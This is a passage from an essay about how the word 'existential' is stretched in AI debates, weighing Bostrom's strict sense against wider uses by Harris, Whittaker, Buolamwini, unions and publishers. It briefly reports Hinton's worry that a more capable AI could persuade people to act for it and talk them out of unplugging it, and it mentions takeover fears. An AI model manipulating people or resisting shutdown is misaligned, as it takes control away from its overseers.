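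She then described the thinking she believed was behind Hinton's remark: "Those aren't existential to me." In her version, the speaker has millions of dollars and investments in many AI startups, and nothing AI does now affects his existence. But it could be affected by a "sci-fi fantasy" in which AI becomes superintelligent and men like him are no longer the most powerful entities in the world.

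The line is Whittaker's, not Hinton's. He had never said "to me", and on CNN he said the opposite, that a takeover would affect everyone. She also responded as if he had flatly denied that present harms were existential, when he had compared them with a takeover. Her complaint about whose fears get heard doesn't depend on his exact words, though. She said that women, particularly women of color, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI, and that the public reacted to Hinton as if "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

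Whittaker wanted to replace the strict sense of "existential" rather than add to it. When the interviewer asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, she said there was no evidence that large models "have the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. A month later, she told a festival audience in Berlin that there was no evidence that AI was on the brink of "malevolent superintelligence or ever will be" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*).

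Neither answer addresses much of Hinton's argument. He said nothing about consciousness on CNN. He worried that a cleverer system would talk people into doing what it wanted, and at a conference the next day he said that machines which can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". A system that persuasive might well talk people out of unplugging it. Whittaker made a stronger point when she asked whose existence the word refers to. Harris's staff later asked the same question, "existential to whom?", though nothing shows that they took it from Whittaker, and Harris kept the threat to humanity on her list.

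### Joy Buolamwini and the "excoded"

Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on the study of face-analysis software, applied the word to present harms in a different way. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI systems, and her book *Unmasking AI* came out on 31 October 2023, the day before Harris's speech.

In the book, Buolamwini uses "existential" only for the hypothetical risks that others warn about. The published excerpt, *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), explains "x-risk" as shorthand for "the hypothetical existential risk posed by AI". She says she wants AI kept out of weapons because it can kill, not because she thinks superintelligent agents pose an existential risk. In another passage, which the newsletter AIPressRoom reposted, she objects that treating "hypothetical existential harms" as more important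 than existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. She adds that companies that claim to fear such harms could show they mean it by not releasing the tools in question.

A few weeks later, Buolamwini gave the abbreviation "x-risk" her own meaning. In its January issue, IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her what she thought of superintelligent AI "posing an existential risk to our species". She replied, "The 'x-risk' I am concerned about is the x-risk of being excoded". The "x" usually stands for "existential", but she uses it for "excoded", her word for being harmed by an AI system. Her answer is about harm to particular people rather than a risk to the species.

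It is more than a pun, because she goes on to talk about death. She mentions autonomous weapons that decide whom to kill, and then AI systems that can "kill people slowly" by denying them adequate health care, housing and economic opportunity. This is the idea of structural violence, that social arrangements can shorten lives without direct violence. On this reading, "existential" refers to a threat to a person's life, which is more literal than most broad uses of the word.

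The people Buolamwini has in mind are often identifiable. In *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, a November 2023 interview (Syed), she describes Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had contractions in a holding cell. Three years earlier, the same department had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters, a case much like that of the young father in Harris's speech. Buolamwini also includes people whom screening software shuts out of jobs, and patients who go without organs or adequate insurance because of biased tools. In the panel discussion *AI Horizons*, the excoded come up in connection with a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare that resembles the case of the senior in Harris's speech. The plaintiffs say the insurer's algorithm is wrong about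 90% of the time.

But Buolamwini's term has no threshold for how serious a harm must be. She told Syed that "we can all be excoded", and one of her examples is the actor Tom Hanks, whose AI-generated double advertised a service he had not endorsed. This wronged Hanks but didn't threaten anyone's life or livelihood. "The x-risk of being excoded" therefore covers more than even the wide sense of "existential" does. Buolamwini's "we can all" also means that anyone might be harmed, whereas Hinton's "we're all in the same boat" means that everyone would be.

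The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, interviewed Buolamwini for its podcast just before the book appeared. The episode has had two titles. *Why AI Bias is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* is probably the original, since the episode's web address still uses it. The Center's site now lists the episode as *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), dated 26 October.

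Podcast producers usually write the titles, so the first title is poor evidence of how Buolamwini herself would put it. According to the accompanying summary, she considers bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies the "most urgent" risks from AI. She could hold that view without thinking these harms are existential in any sense. The later title keeps her point that anyone can be affected but omits the disputed word.

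### Actors, writers and publishers

Harris did not call job loss existential, but other people did, mostly on behalf of an occupation or an industry. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won restrictions on the use of AI. AI had looked like one of their lesser demands at the start, but by the end it had become "an existential rallying cry", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). The reporter thought writers' room minimums (a required number of writers on a show) and residuals (the fees writers earn when a show is reused) did not work well on picket signs, while the threat from AI made the writers' plight vivid. Here "existential" refers to the future of screenwriting as a job, and the reporter does not dispute or endorse any claim about human extinction.

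The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has tended to speak more plainly. An AI-generated performer called Tilly Norwood attracted attention in September 2025. In a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *SAG-AFTRA slams AI actor Tilly Norwood as synthetic and soulless* (2025), the union accused Norwood's makers of using stolen performances "to put actors out of work, jeopardizing performer livelihoods". The union again referred to livelihoods early in 2026, when it criticized ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns 'Unacceptable' Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* quotes a spokesperson who said that such copying "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood".

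That March the union was bargaining for a "Tilly tax" on AI characters in films, Swezey (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*. The choice of words may simply reflect what unions do, since it is easier to see how a contract could put a price on lost work than how it could settle an existential threat.

The strict sense came back into the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said the technology could "kill all humans" within the next decade. The heads of several leading AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown. The Verge, a technology site, asked Hollywood for its reaction. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East replied, but the studios did not. According to the article, part of which is reproduced in Labor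 Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026), labor groups were urging the public "to stay focused on what's already happening".

The Verge's writer said the tools film studios use threaten some human jobs, but did not call that threat existential. The writer said the tools "do not seem to be as existentially dangerous" as the systems that had alarmed Coxon. Hinton had made almost the same comparison in 2023, also using the word "existentially."

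Erik Barmack, a columnist on the entertainment business, made fun of the warnings. The summary line of *What Happens When AI Goes Rogue Inside Netflix, Disney and Paramount?* (Barmack, 2026) notes that AI chief executives had spent the weekend warning that their technology could destroy humanity, and continues, "But first it might release your movie without you". The joke suggests that Hollywood will notice a professional embarrassment sooner than the end of the world. Barmack mocks the strict sense of "existential" here, but he does not apply the word to the harms film producers face.

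News publishers have been more willing to call a present harm existential. Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, told a conference in New York on 21 October 2026 that AI search was an "existential issue" for the industry. He said that under a "social contract" lasting 27 or 28 years, publishers let search engines copy their pages, and the search engines sent them readers. AI search uses those pages to write an answer, so readers have less reason to visit the site that published the reporting.

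Lanzone wanted a commercial remedy, with AI companies sending the traffic back. Katz (2026) changed his "issue" to a "threat" in the headline, *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*, much as The New York Times had turned Harris's question into a statement. This use adds a sense to the word without changing the strict one. It is among the least surprising of the wide uses, because a business without income does cease to exist, and people had said similar things about Uber and taxi firms a decade earlier.

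A newsletter headline from The Information, *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers*, plays on two senses of "existential": the threat to humanity that readers expect, and the threat to publishers named in the last two words. The text underneath says "it's not just humanity" that people in AI fear they could wipe out, and adds in brackets that publishers are people too. The occasion was a court filing by The New York Times Company and other publishers in a copyright case.

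AI does not threaten all workers, so nobody can call it existential for workers in general. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, found some American unions pressing for protection from AI while the building trades were already profiting from the construction of data centers. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reported that union leaders who embraced the technology were also facing resistance from their own members. An electrician wiring a data center could belong to the same labor movement as an illustrator losing commissions to the models inside it. The phrase "existential for illustrators" at least has a definite meaning, but extending it to all of labor would make it false of the electrician.

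### Democracy and the press

Harris's question about democracy concerned an institution. The two camps are closer on this subject than on others. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement at the end of May 2023, had told O'Brien at the start of that month that his "main concern" was people exploiting AI systems "to destabilize democracies, for cyber attacks, disinformation". He did not call the threat to democracy existential, and he saw no need to choose between that danger and the risk of extinction.

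Reporting can also turn a warning about humanity into one about democracy, sometimes by accident. On 28 May 2023 the American public broadcaster NPR aired a report on Hinton by Bobby Allyn. In one clip Hinton says there is a serious danger that machines will soon be smarter than people, acquire bad motives "and take control". Allyn (2023) then tells listeners that Hinton "isn't talking about a robot invasion of the White House" but about disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections.

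Hinton had just described control passing to machines, which is a different danger from people using machines to deceive voters. He does worry about manipulation, and Allyn may have had other parts of the interview in mind. Allyn presumably wanted to make a strange idea sound reasonable, and he did it by replacing a threat to humanity with a threat to an election. Whittaker had deliberately replaced the strict sense of "existential" because she thought it a fantasy, whereas Allyn changed Hinton's meaning while introducing him as someone Washington should listen to.

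Journalists have also claimed that AI threatens an institution without calling the threat "existential". Jason Pramas argues in Portside's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026) that publishers must fight "tech oligarchs" or "we lose the Fourth Estate", meaning the press as a check on power. He is worried about a loss to citizens generally, whereas Lanzone was worried about an industry's income. Pramas stops short of the strict sense of "existential", conceding at the start that one can't yet call AI "harmful to literally everyone", but he says it is already harming large numbers of people through their jobs and health.

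### Human judgment

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, used "existential" in a sense closer to existentialism. *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (Eisikovits, 2023), published in Scientific American on 12 July, describes the risk in its subheading as "more philosophical than apocalyptic".

Eisikovits begins with the standard stories about machines that pursue a goal too literally, such as the paperclip maker and an AI that shuts down phone networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can reach a popular restaurant before its user gets a table. He considers such catastrophic fears "overblown and misdirected". He thinks the real loss is gradual. As people hand over more decisions to algorithms, they get worse at making judgments and thinking critically, and they have fewer chance encounters.

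Eisikovits writes that the "human species will survive such losses" but that "our way of existing will be impoverished". He adds that fantasies about a coming cataclysm "obscure these more subtle costs", and he ends with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

He later explained the mechanism by comparing judgment to a muscle that weakens when nobody uses it. Deciding whether someone should get a promotion or a mortgage used to require a person to weigh many particulars, he says in CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of everyday artificial intelligence*. Buolamwini would worry about the applicant whom mortgage software turns down, whereas Eisikovits worries about the loan officer, who may lose that judgment even in a comfortable job with nothing to complain about.

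Eisikovits is concerned with humanity as a whole, as in the strict sense, but he sees a danger to the quality of human life, not its continuation. He replaces the popular version of the strict sense, in which "existential" means extinction. Bostrom's definition could in principle include an impoverished humanity if the loss were drastic and permanent, but Eisikovits doesn't claim that it would be either. He describes a gradual erosion of abilities through disuse, which people can sometimes reverse.

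Existential-risk researchers have given him some excuse for reclaiming the word. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, says that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means, and that these philosophers treat it as a synonym for "the totality of human existence put into crisis". Bostrom defined "existential risk" with some care, so the criticism goes too far if it implies that they left their subject undefined. But his definition covered only the full phrase, which left open the meaning of the adjective, with its older associations of freedom and meaning.

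### Critics who refuse the word

Many people in the ethics camp do not want to call present harms existential, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies AI. Their 2023 article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and calls these "actually existing dangers". Less than three months later, Harris's speech included two of these harms, wrongful arrest and deepfake pornography, in her examples of a father in prison and a woman threatened by her partner.

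Harris asked whether such harms were existential, whereas Bender and Hanna contrast them with "the imagined potential to wipe out humanity" and call them the real threat. The subheading of the Scientific American version dismisses talk of existential risk as "glorified press releases". If the term is company publicity, an opponent of the companies has little reason to use it. Bender and Hanna's other examples, such as wage theft by software that manages workers, are serious whether or not they are called existential. Mitchell's reply to Hinton and the excerpt from Buolamwini's book make the same contrast, so Buolamwini has in effect both called present harms existential and contrasted them with existential risk.

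People outside the ethics camp have also rejected talk of existential risk. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that discussing an "extinction-level event" was unproductive and harmful to practical policy. Hinton is an investor in Cohere. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position of people who fear existential risk "non-scientific" and warned that the regulation they wanted could create a cartel of approved companies. As Meyer noted, Andreessen and Whittaker agreed on a good deal here but drew opposite conclusions, because Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Knowing that a critic "rejects existential risk" therefore tells readers almost nothing about the critic's view of biased software.

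Three years after Harris's speech, the entertainment site TheWrap published *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis prompted by a former Anthropic employee's warning. The article uses "existential dangers" in the strict sense and suggests that readers discuss regulation instead.

Another option is to keep the meaning of "existential" and widen that of "safety". In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe.

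To show that the field was already broader, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. The most common concern was noise and outliers, meaning errors that arise when data are faulty or unusual. Other papers dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems, or with systems that nobody monitors properly.

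The result depends heavily on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and plenty of engineers work on robust software without thinking of themselves as AI safety researchers. They also left out, as they acknowledge, the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Their count shows that a great deal of published work on making AI dependable has nothing to do with extinction, but not how much of that work belongs to the "AI safety" that Hinton's supporters and critics were arguing about.

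## Is harm to one person existential? The argument tested

Harris asked whether a cancelled health plan is existential for the man who loses it, and left her audience to work out what would follow if it were. An argument that makes full use of the word would go like this:

1. A threat is existential if it endangers the existence of its referent, the person or thing under threat.
2. A single person can be a referent.
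3. Harms such as wrongful imprisonment and deepfake abuse endanger a person's existence, or life as that person knew it.
4. Existential threats deserve the highest priority.
5. Therefore these harms deserve the highest priority.

Harris did not set out these steps, and she asserted neither the fourth nor the fifth. The reconstruction is still worth testing because the claim about priority is the main reason to dispute the word, since without that claim, calling a harm existential only emphasizes that it is grave.

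### Whose existence?

Premise 1 agrees with an established usage in the study of international relations. In *Security* (1998), the book that sets out securitisation theory at length, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treat security as a kind of politics that can arise over many subjects besides war. In their theory, a referent, the thing said to be threatened, must have a legitimate claim to survive. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, includes a particular industry or trade among the possible referents. By this standard, Jim Lanzone of Yahoo used the word correctly when he called AI search an existential issue for publishers. The strict sense of "existential" covers only the case where the referent is humanity.

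A defender of the strict sense can reply that "existential risk" is a technical term, and that nobody can work out a technical term's meaning from its parts. Physicists define work as force multiplied by distance, so by their definition a guard who stands at a door all night does no work on it, even though he has done his job. This reply supports Bostrom's use of "existential risk", but it gives his followers no special claim to the word "existential" or to "existential threat", which politicians had used for decades when talking about states.

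The guide's list of referents does not include individuals, although premise 2 looks obvious because a person can cease to exist. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver explains why he wanted to keep individuals out. He was criticizing Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had built a theory of security on four needs of the individual: survival, development, freedom and identity. He argued that almost anything can frustrate one of those needs, so almost anything becomes a security problem and the concept is "emptied of content". He concluded that the concept of security refers to the state.

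His objection is about usefulness, and it is a stronger objection to counting all four needs than to counting harm to individuals. If only survival counted, the list of threats to individuals would be very long, but it would not include a cancelled flight. The problem arises when freedom and identity also count, which is roughly the effect of the phrase "life as that person knew it" in premise 3.

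There is also a good argument for letting a person be a referent. Lene Hansen, who works in the same tradition as Wæver, has argued that a theory centered on the declarations of powerful people may help silence those most exposed to violence because of their gender. Critical Legal Thinking lists this among the main criticisms of the school. The criticism closely fits the woman in Harris's speech. If her partner is threatening her with fake explicit photographs, speaking out may make her situation worse, and no minister is likely to declare her survival a matter of state.

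Premise 2 therefore holds, but accepting it means counting every serious illness, violent partner and icy road as an existential threat to somebody, and there are an enormous number of such threats.

### Bostrom's grid

Premise 3 is about how badly a harm affects its victim. Bostrom addressed this in 2002, in the paper that defined existential risk. He described the size of a risk by its scope (the number of people at risk), its intensity (how badly each would fare) and its probability (the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). Scope and intensity form a grid with six cells, shown here with his examples.

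| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

In the original printing, the entry for a personal, terminal risk was "Death". But Bostrom also counted as "terminal" anything that irreversibly cripples its victims in ways that radically reduce their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to, such as permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence.

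The ruin of one life therefore belongs in a separate cell, two rows below the one he called existential. Someone who accepts the scheme can agree with Harris that a harm has destroyed a man's life without calling that harm existential.

Bostrom also recognized that one event can belong in different cells of the grid for different people. He did not count a short-lived Nazi-style empire as an existential risk, but he wrote that it might be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted. Harris's staff said she often asked, "Existential to whom?" Bostrom's grid can be used to answer that question, though it labels such harms "terminal" rather than "existential."

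The cases in the dispute are harder to classify than Bostrom's examples. A cancelled health plan is comparable to the stolen car if the man is well and has new cover within a month. If he needs a drug he cannot afford without insurance, the cancellation may kill him. Harris did not say which situation she had in mind. In most real cases, losing a plan raises the chance of a terminal outcome by an amount that depends on the man's health, his savings and how quickly somebody corrects the mistake.

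Whether wrongful imprisonment is existential for the prisoner depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom counts life in prison as terminal. A night in a police cell is not terminal, and ten years falls somewhere between. A father who comes home after ten years may find work again, but he can't get back the years he missed of his children's childhood, and Bostrom gives no threshold for how much of a life a person must lose. Harris complicated the case further by asking whether the imprisonment is existential for the prisoner's family, who are alive and free.

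A suicide after deepfake abuse is a death, so it goes in the same cell as the car crash. But Harris described a woman under threat, and suicide is one of many possible outcomes. The abuse can be serious enough for the police and the courts without being terminal, and classing every case as terminal would falsely and cruelly tell victims that they cannot recover.

The destruction of a small people is the most awkward case for the strict sense. Bostrom put genocide in the local, terminal cell of his grid, noting that several Indian nations had been annihilated. A people destroyed in this way has gone out of existence, and most English speakers would call the threat to it existential. Its destruction also closely resembles an existential catastrophe. In a later version of the grid, which the IEET essay reproduces, existential risks are "transgenerational", meaning that they affect every generation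 that could come to exist as well as the people now alive. Destroying a people likewise prevents all its later generations. The strict sense excludes this case only because the rest of humanity survives.

The end of an occupation has no settled place on Bostrom's grid. If AI ended illustration as a paid trade, most illustrators would find other work, some would never recover, and nearly all would survive. The loss would be mostly endurable for the illustrators but terminal for the trade, so the label depends on whether it is applied to the people or the trade. Democracy raises the same difficulty, because the grid counts people and has no row for institutions.

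Premise 3 is therefore true of some of these harms and false of others, unless "life as that person knew it" is read very broadly. Emigration and the birth of a first child both end life as a person knew it. Bostrom's "terminal" covers more than death, but it requires a loss that is both radical and irreversible, and the phrase in premise 3 requires neither.

By this point, "existential" has a looser meaning in two respects. The scope has shrunk from humanity to one person, and the severity from destruction to upheaval. Someone could accept the first change but not the second, holding that a threat to kill one man is existential for him but a threat to bankrupt him is not. Harris's speech made both changes at once, so a listener who agreed with the change in scope might not notice the change in severity.

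Joy Buolamwini's book also moves from lethal weapons to the deaths of individuals to structural violence without distinguishing them, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They are equally critical of the safety camp, saying that Yoshua Bengio has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably and that Joseph Carlsmith's paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does not define "existential risk" despite using it in the title. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so the criticism of that side is hardly partisan.

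### Why existential threats come first

There are real arguments for premise 4, but they concern particular referents. Wæver's classic argument is that a state must deal with a threat to its survival before anything else, because a state that fails to do so ceases to be sovereign and "all other questions will become irrelevant". The argument also works for a single patient arranging his own affairs, since he will have no use for a pension if he dies.

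The argument does not work for a legislature deciding what to do about the patient. If he dies, the legislature still faces every other question, including everyone else's health plans. When the threat is to humanity, the people setting priorities are among the victims, and nobody would be left to carry on. That is why existential threats in the strict sense have a claim to priority, and the reason does not apply when the threat is to one person.

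Bostrom's four reasons for treating existential risks as a special class work no better when applied to individuals. Humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error. Institutions and attitudes developed for other dangers may not suit this one. Protection against it is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply and which may require countries to act together. And the harm is greater if future generations count.

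Bostrom's reasons mostly don't apply to a wrongful arrest based on faulty facial recognition. A police force can learn from its first such mistake, though the Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff three years after Robert Williams, which suggests that it doesn't always do so. Courts, compensation and rules of evidence already exist, and one country can act without waiting for the rest. Bostrom's second reason may partly apply, since a person may never find out that an algorithm made the decision and so may not know there is anything to appeal. That is a reason to improve the courts, but not to put the arrest ahead of everything else.

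The wide sense also makes premise 4 impossible to act on. Bostrom turned the priority of existential risk into a rule he called "maxipok", under which people should maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He presented it as a guide for utilitarian concerns, so even in the strict sense its force depends on a moral view that many people reject. In the wide sense, a government following the rule would have to maximize the probability that nobody's life is ruined. That probability is zero under every policy, so the government could not use the rule to choose between policies.

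The argument therefore depends on changing the meaning of "existential", because no single meaning makes all four premises true. In the wide sense, premises 1 and 2 are acceptable and premise 3 is sometimes true, but premise 4 is false. In the strict sense, premise 4 has serious defenders, but the word cannot refer to a threat to one person.

Bostrom wrote that the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were tragic for the people they struck, but that for humankind as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Critics of the safety camp who find this chilling are objecting to premise 4, the idea that threats to humanity's future far outweigh everything else. They would do better to argue against that ranking than to accept it and put other harms at the top.

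It would be easier to defend a weaker fourth premise, that threats to someone's life or liberty should come before threats to lesser interests. Emergency wards set priorities this way. It would follow that a regulator should fix an algorithm that cuts patients off from dialysis before fixing one that recommends films poorly. This conclusion is useful and doesn't depend on any comparison with extinction.

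### A hypothetical example in numbers

Suppose a faulty hospital algorithm will kill 1,000 people unless somebody repairs it, and an advanced AI system has a 1-in-8-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they will. That is 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 for the algorithm and 8,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 1,000 for the advanced system.

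Only the advanced system poses an existential threat in the strict sense, though both systems do in the wide sense. Neither label shows that the expected deaths are equal, and neither would change if they stopped being equal. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 8,000, the expected deaths would rise to a million, and at 1 in 8 billion they would fall to one, but the danger would be existential in the strict sense in both cases. People in the safety camp generally think the real chance is far higher than 1 in 8 million, but they have to defend that claim about probability separately.

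The answer also depends on how much we can reduce each risk. Bostrom noted that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can change its probability significantly. If the same sum of money could either repair the hospital algorithm completely or reduce the chance of extinction from the advanced system by a tenth, it would save 1,000 expected lives if spent on the algorithm and 100 if spent on the advanced system.

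Counting future generations can overturn this comparison. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10^16 lives. On that estimate, a 1-in-8-million chance of losing it is an expected loss of 1.25 billion lives, more than a million times the algorithm's toll. But he also noted that this multiplier depends on how much we discount benefits to later people. Suppose each generation has 8 billion members and counts for 10% less than the one before. All generations together, however many there are, then count for at most ten times as much as the present one, and the expected loss is about 10,000 lives. For someone who gives no weight to people who may never be born, the expected loss is again 1,000 lives.

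The two harms also differ in certainty. The hospital deaths will happen unless somebody acts, whereas the advanced system will almost certainly kill nobody. Someone who dislikes spending money on something that will probably make no difference will repair the algorithm, while someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome will work on the advanced system. Investigators can count deaths in hospital records, but a 1-in-8-million chance of something that has never happened is a judgment. Bostrom thought we must still act on our best subjective estimate. If this one were wrong by up to a factor of a hundred in either direction, the expected deaths would lie between 10 and 100,000.

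Fairness depends on who bears the risk. If the algorithm's 1,000 victims were equally likely to be anyone on Earth, each person's chance of being killed would be 1,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 8 million. That is the same as each person's chance of being killed by the advanced system. But hospital software puts only some people at risk. If all the victims come from a group of 100,000 patients, each patient has a 1-in-100 chance of death and everybody else has none. Many people would think those patients had a stronger complaint, especially if they were already poor or badly treated, or if a company had profited from the fault. The ethics camp therefore has a strong argument from fairness, which does not depend on the word "existential".

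### A more modest reading of Harris

Harris introduced her examples as "additional threats that also demand our action" and never ranked them against the larger dangers. On the most charitable reading, she claimed only that governments must not ignore a cancelled health plan or a wrongful arrest because they are focused on bioweapons. That claim is true and doesn't depend on premise 4.

The case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on calling them "existential". Harris was answering people who, according to her staff, wanted an overriding focus on catastrophic threats. Their position amounts to saying that existential threats come first, and that these harms can wait because they are not existential. She could deny that a harm has to be existential before anyone acts on it, or insist that these harms are existential.

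Harris gave two answers. The first, her phrase about additional threats, is a good one. The second, her four questions, is weaker because it accepts her opponents' test and argues that her examples pass it. A worker whose employer's software takes a few dollars from her pay each week has a real grievance, but it will never pass that test. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender could easily include wage theft by software in their list of harms because they never adopted the test.

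Unlike the first answer, however, Harris's questions let the audience see the loss from the patient's side, where it may be total. A listener can learn something from that view without using it to decide how to divide a budget.

### Four descriptions of the same move

Philosophers, psychologists and political scientists have studied what happens when people stretch a word like "existential", and they have identified different features of the process.

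In a 1938 paper, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definition. Some words have both a descriptive meaning and an emotional charge, and a speaker who changes the description while keeping the charge can redirect people's feelings toward something new. "Existential" is a good candidate because it carries alarm, which Harris's questions attached to the loss of a health plan. But the safety camp is open to the same criticism. Bostrom also took an emotionally charged word and supplied his own criteria, though he published his definition, so readers could see what they were being asked to accept.

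Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, thought Stevenson had an important insight but did not want to rely on his theory of emotional meaning. They call their own account metalinguistic negotiation. One of their examples is a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast he was and which races he had won. One side used "athlete" for animals as well as people and the other only for people, so each said something true in its own sense of the word. They still disagreed, because each was tacitly recommending a way of using the word.

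Such disputes can be worth having. Two cooks may agree exactly on how a chili tastes and still argue over whether it is "spicy", because once they call it spicy they will stop adding chili peppers. Plunkett and Sundell make the same point about whether to call the American anti-drug effort a "war", since it matters a great deal whether people see a policy as treating a social problem or as part of a military campaign. In the dispute over AI, much attention and money may depend on whether people agree to call a harm existential.

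Their account also separates the fact of how people use "existential" from the choice of how to use it. English speakers plainly do apply the word to things smaller than humanity, so Harris made no mistake about the language. Whether people discussing AI should use it this way is open to negotiation, since a usage can be correct English and still be a bad habit to recommend.

The quarrel is partly about words, but it is also about facts and priorities. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over how a word should be used is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The exchange between Geoffrey Hinton and Meredith Whittaker supports her view. If they agreed on a definition, Hinton would still expect machines to become capable of taking over, Whittaker would still see no evidence for it, and they would still disagree about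 which dangers deserve the most attention.

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of what a concept covers. He found that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, had spread over recent decades, outward to new kinds of things and downward to milder ones. "Existential" has likewise spread outward to the end of a trade or the loss of human judgment, and downward from the death of everyone to the ruin of one person.

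Concept creep fits the history of the phrase "existential risk" better than the history of the adjective "existential". The phrase started with a narrow definition, and people later applied it to giant sequoias. The adjective had referred to the lives of individuals long before Bostrom used it, so applying it to one patient is, in a way, a return to an older use. Concept creep is also not always a fault, since a concept of harm may expand because people have become more sensitive to suffering they used to overlook. Harris's supporters could describe her speech this way.

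In securitisation theory, an official who declares that something faces an existential threat is also claiming the right to break the normal rules to save it. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until the relevant audience agrees. Critical Legal Thinking illustrates the power of a successful move by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill many more people each year, but governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

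*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, describes talk of existential risk from AI as a move of this type, because it attracts political attention, authority and regulatory resources. Harris's speech only partly fits that description. She declared, or nearly declared, an existential threat, but she asked for legislation, technical standards, voluntary commitments from companies and money from foundations, all of which belong to normal politics. The theory's milder term for bringing a neglected problem into public policy, politicization, describes her proposals better than securitization does.

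Harris might have struggled to go further. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that uses of AI which people know first-hand will be harder to securitize than abstract threats, because people's own experience competes with the frightening story. If the prediction is right, a faulty insurance algorithm is harder to present as an emergency than a superintelligence nobody has encountered. However, the prediction comes from theory and still has to be tested by opinion research.

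The ethics camp has reason to be glad if the attempt to call present AI harms existential fails. Wæver warned that calling something a security problem gives the state a leading role, and that this "is not always an improvement". The young father in Harris's example is in prison because the police trusted facial recognition, so giving the government emergency powers over AI would be an odd remedy.

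### Widening "AI safety" instead

Harris made two proposals about words, which people often treat as one. She proposed a use of "existential" implicitly, through questions, and explicitly defined "AI safety" to cover every kind of AI risk. She linked the two with "accordingly", as if the broad definition followed from the questions. It doesn't, but there are better arguments for it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the fullest philosophical defense of the broad definition. It distinguishes three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines the field by its method, as a branch of the discipline that makes aircraft and power plants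 dependable.

They argue that many researchers profess the Safety Conception but follow the Catastrophic one in practice. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are applying "manifest" and the one that actually guides their decisions "operative". Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, opens with a definition that covers accidents, misuse and other harm, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. The British government similarly paired a broad definition with a narrow agenda before the Bletchley summit.

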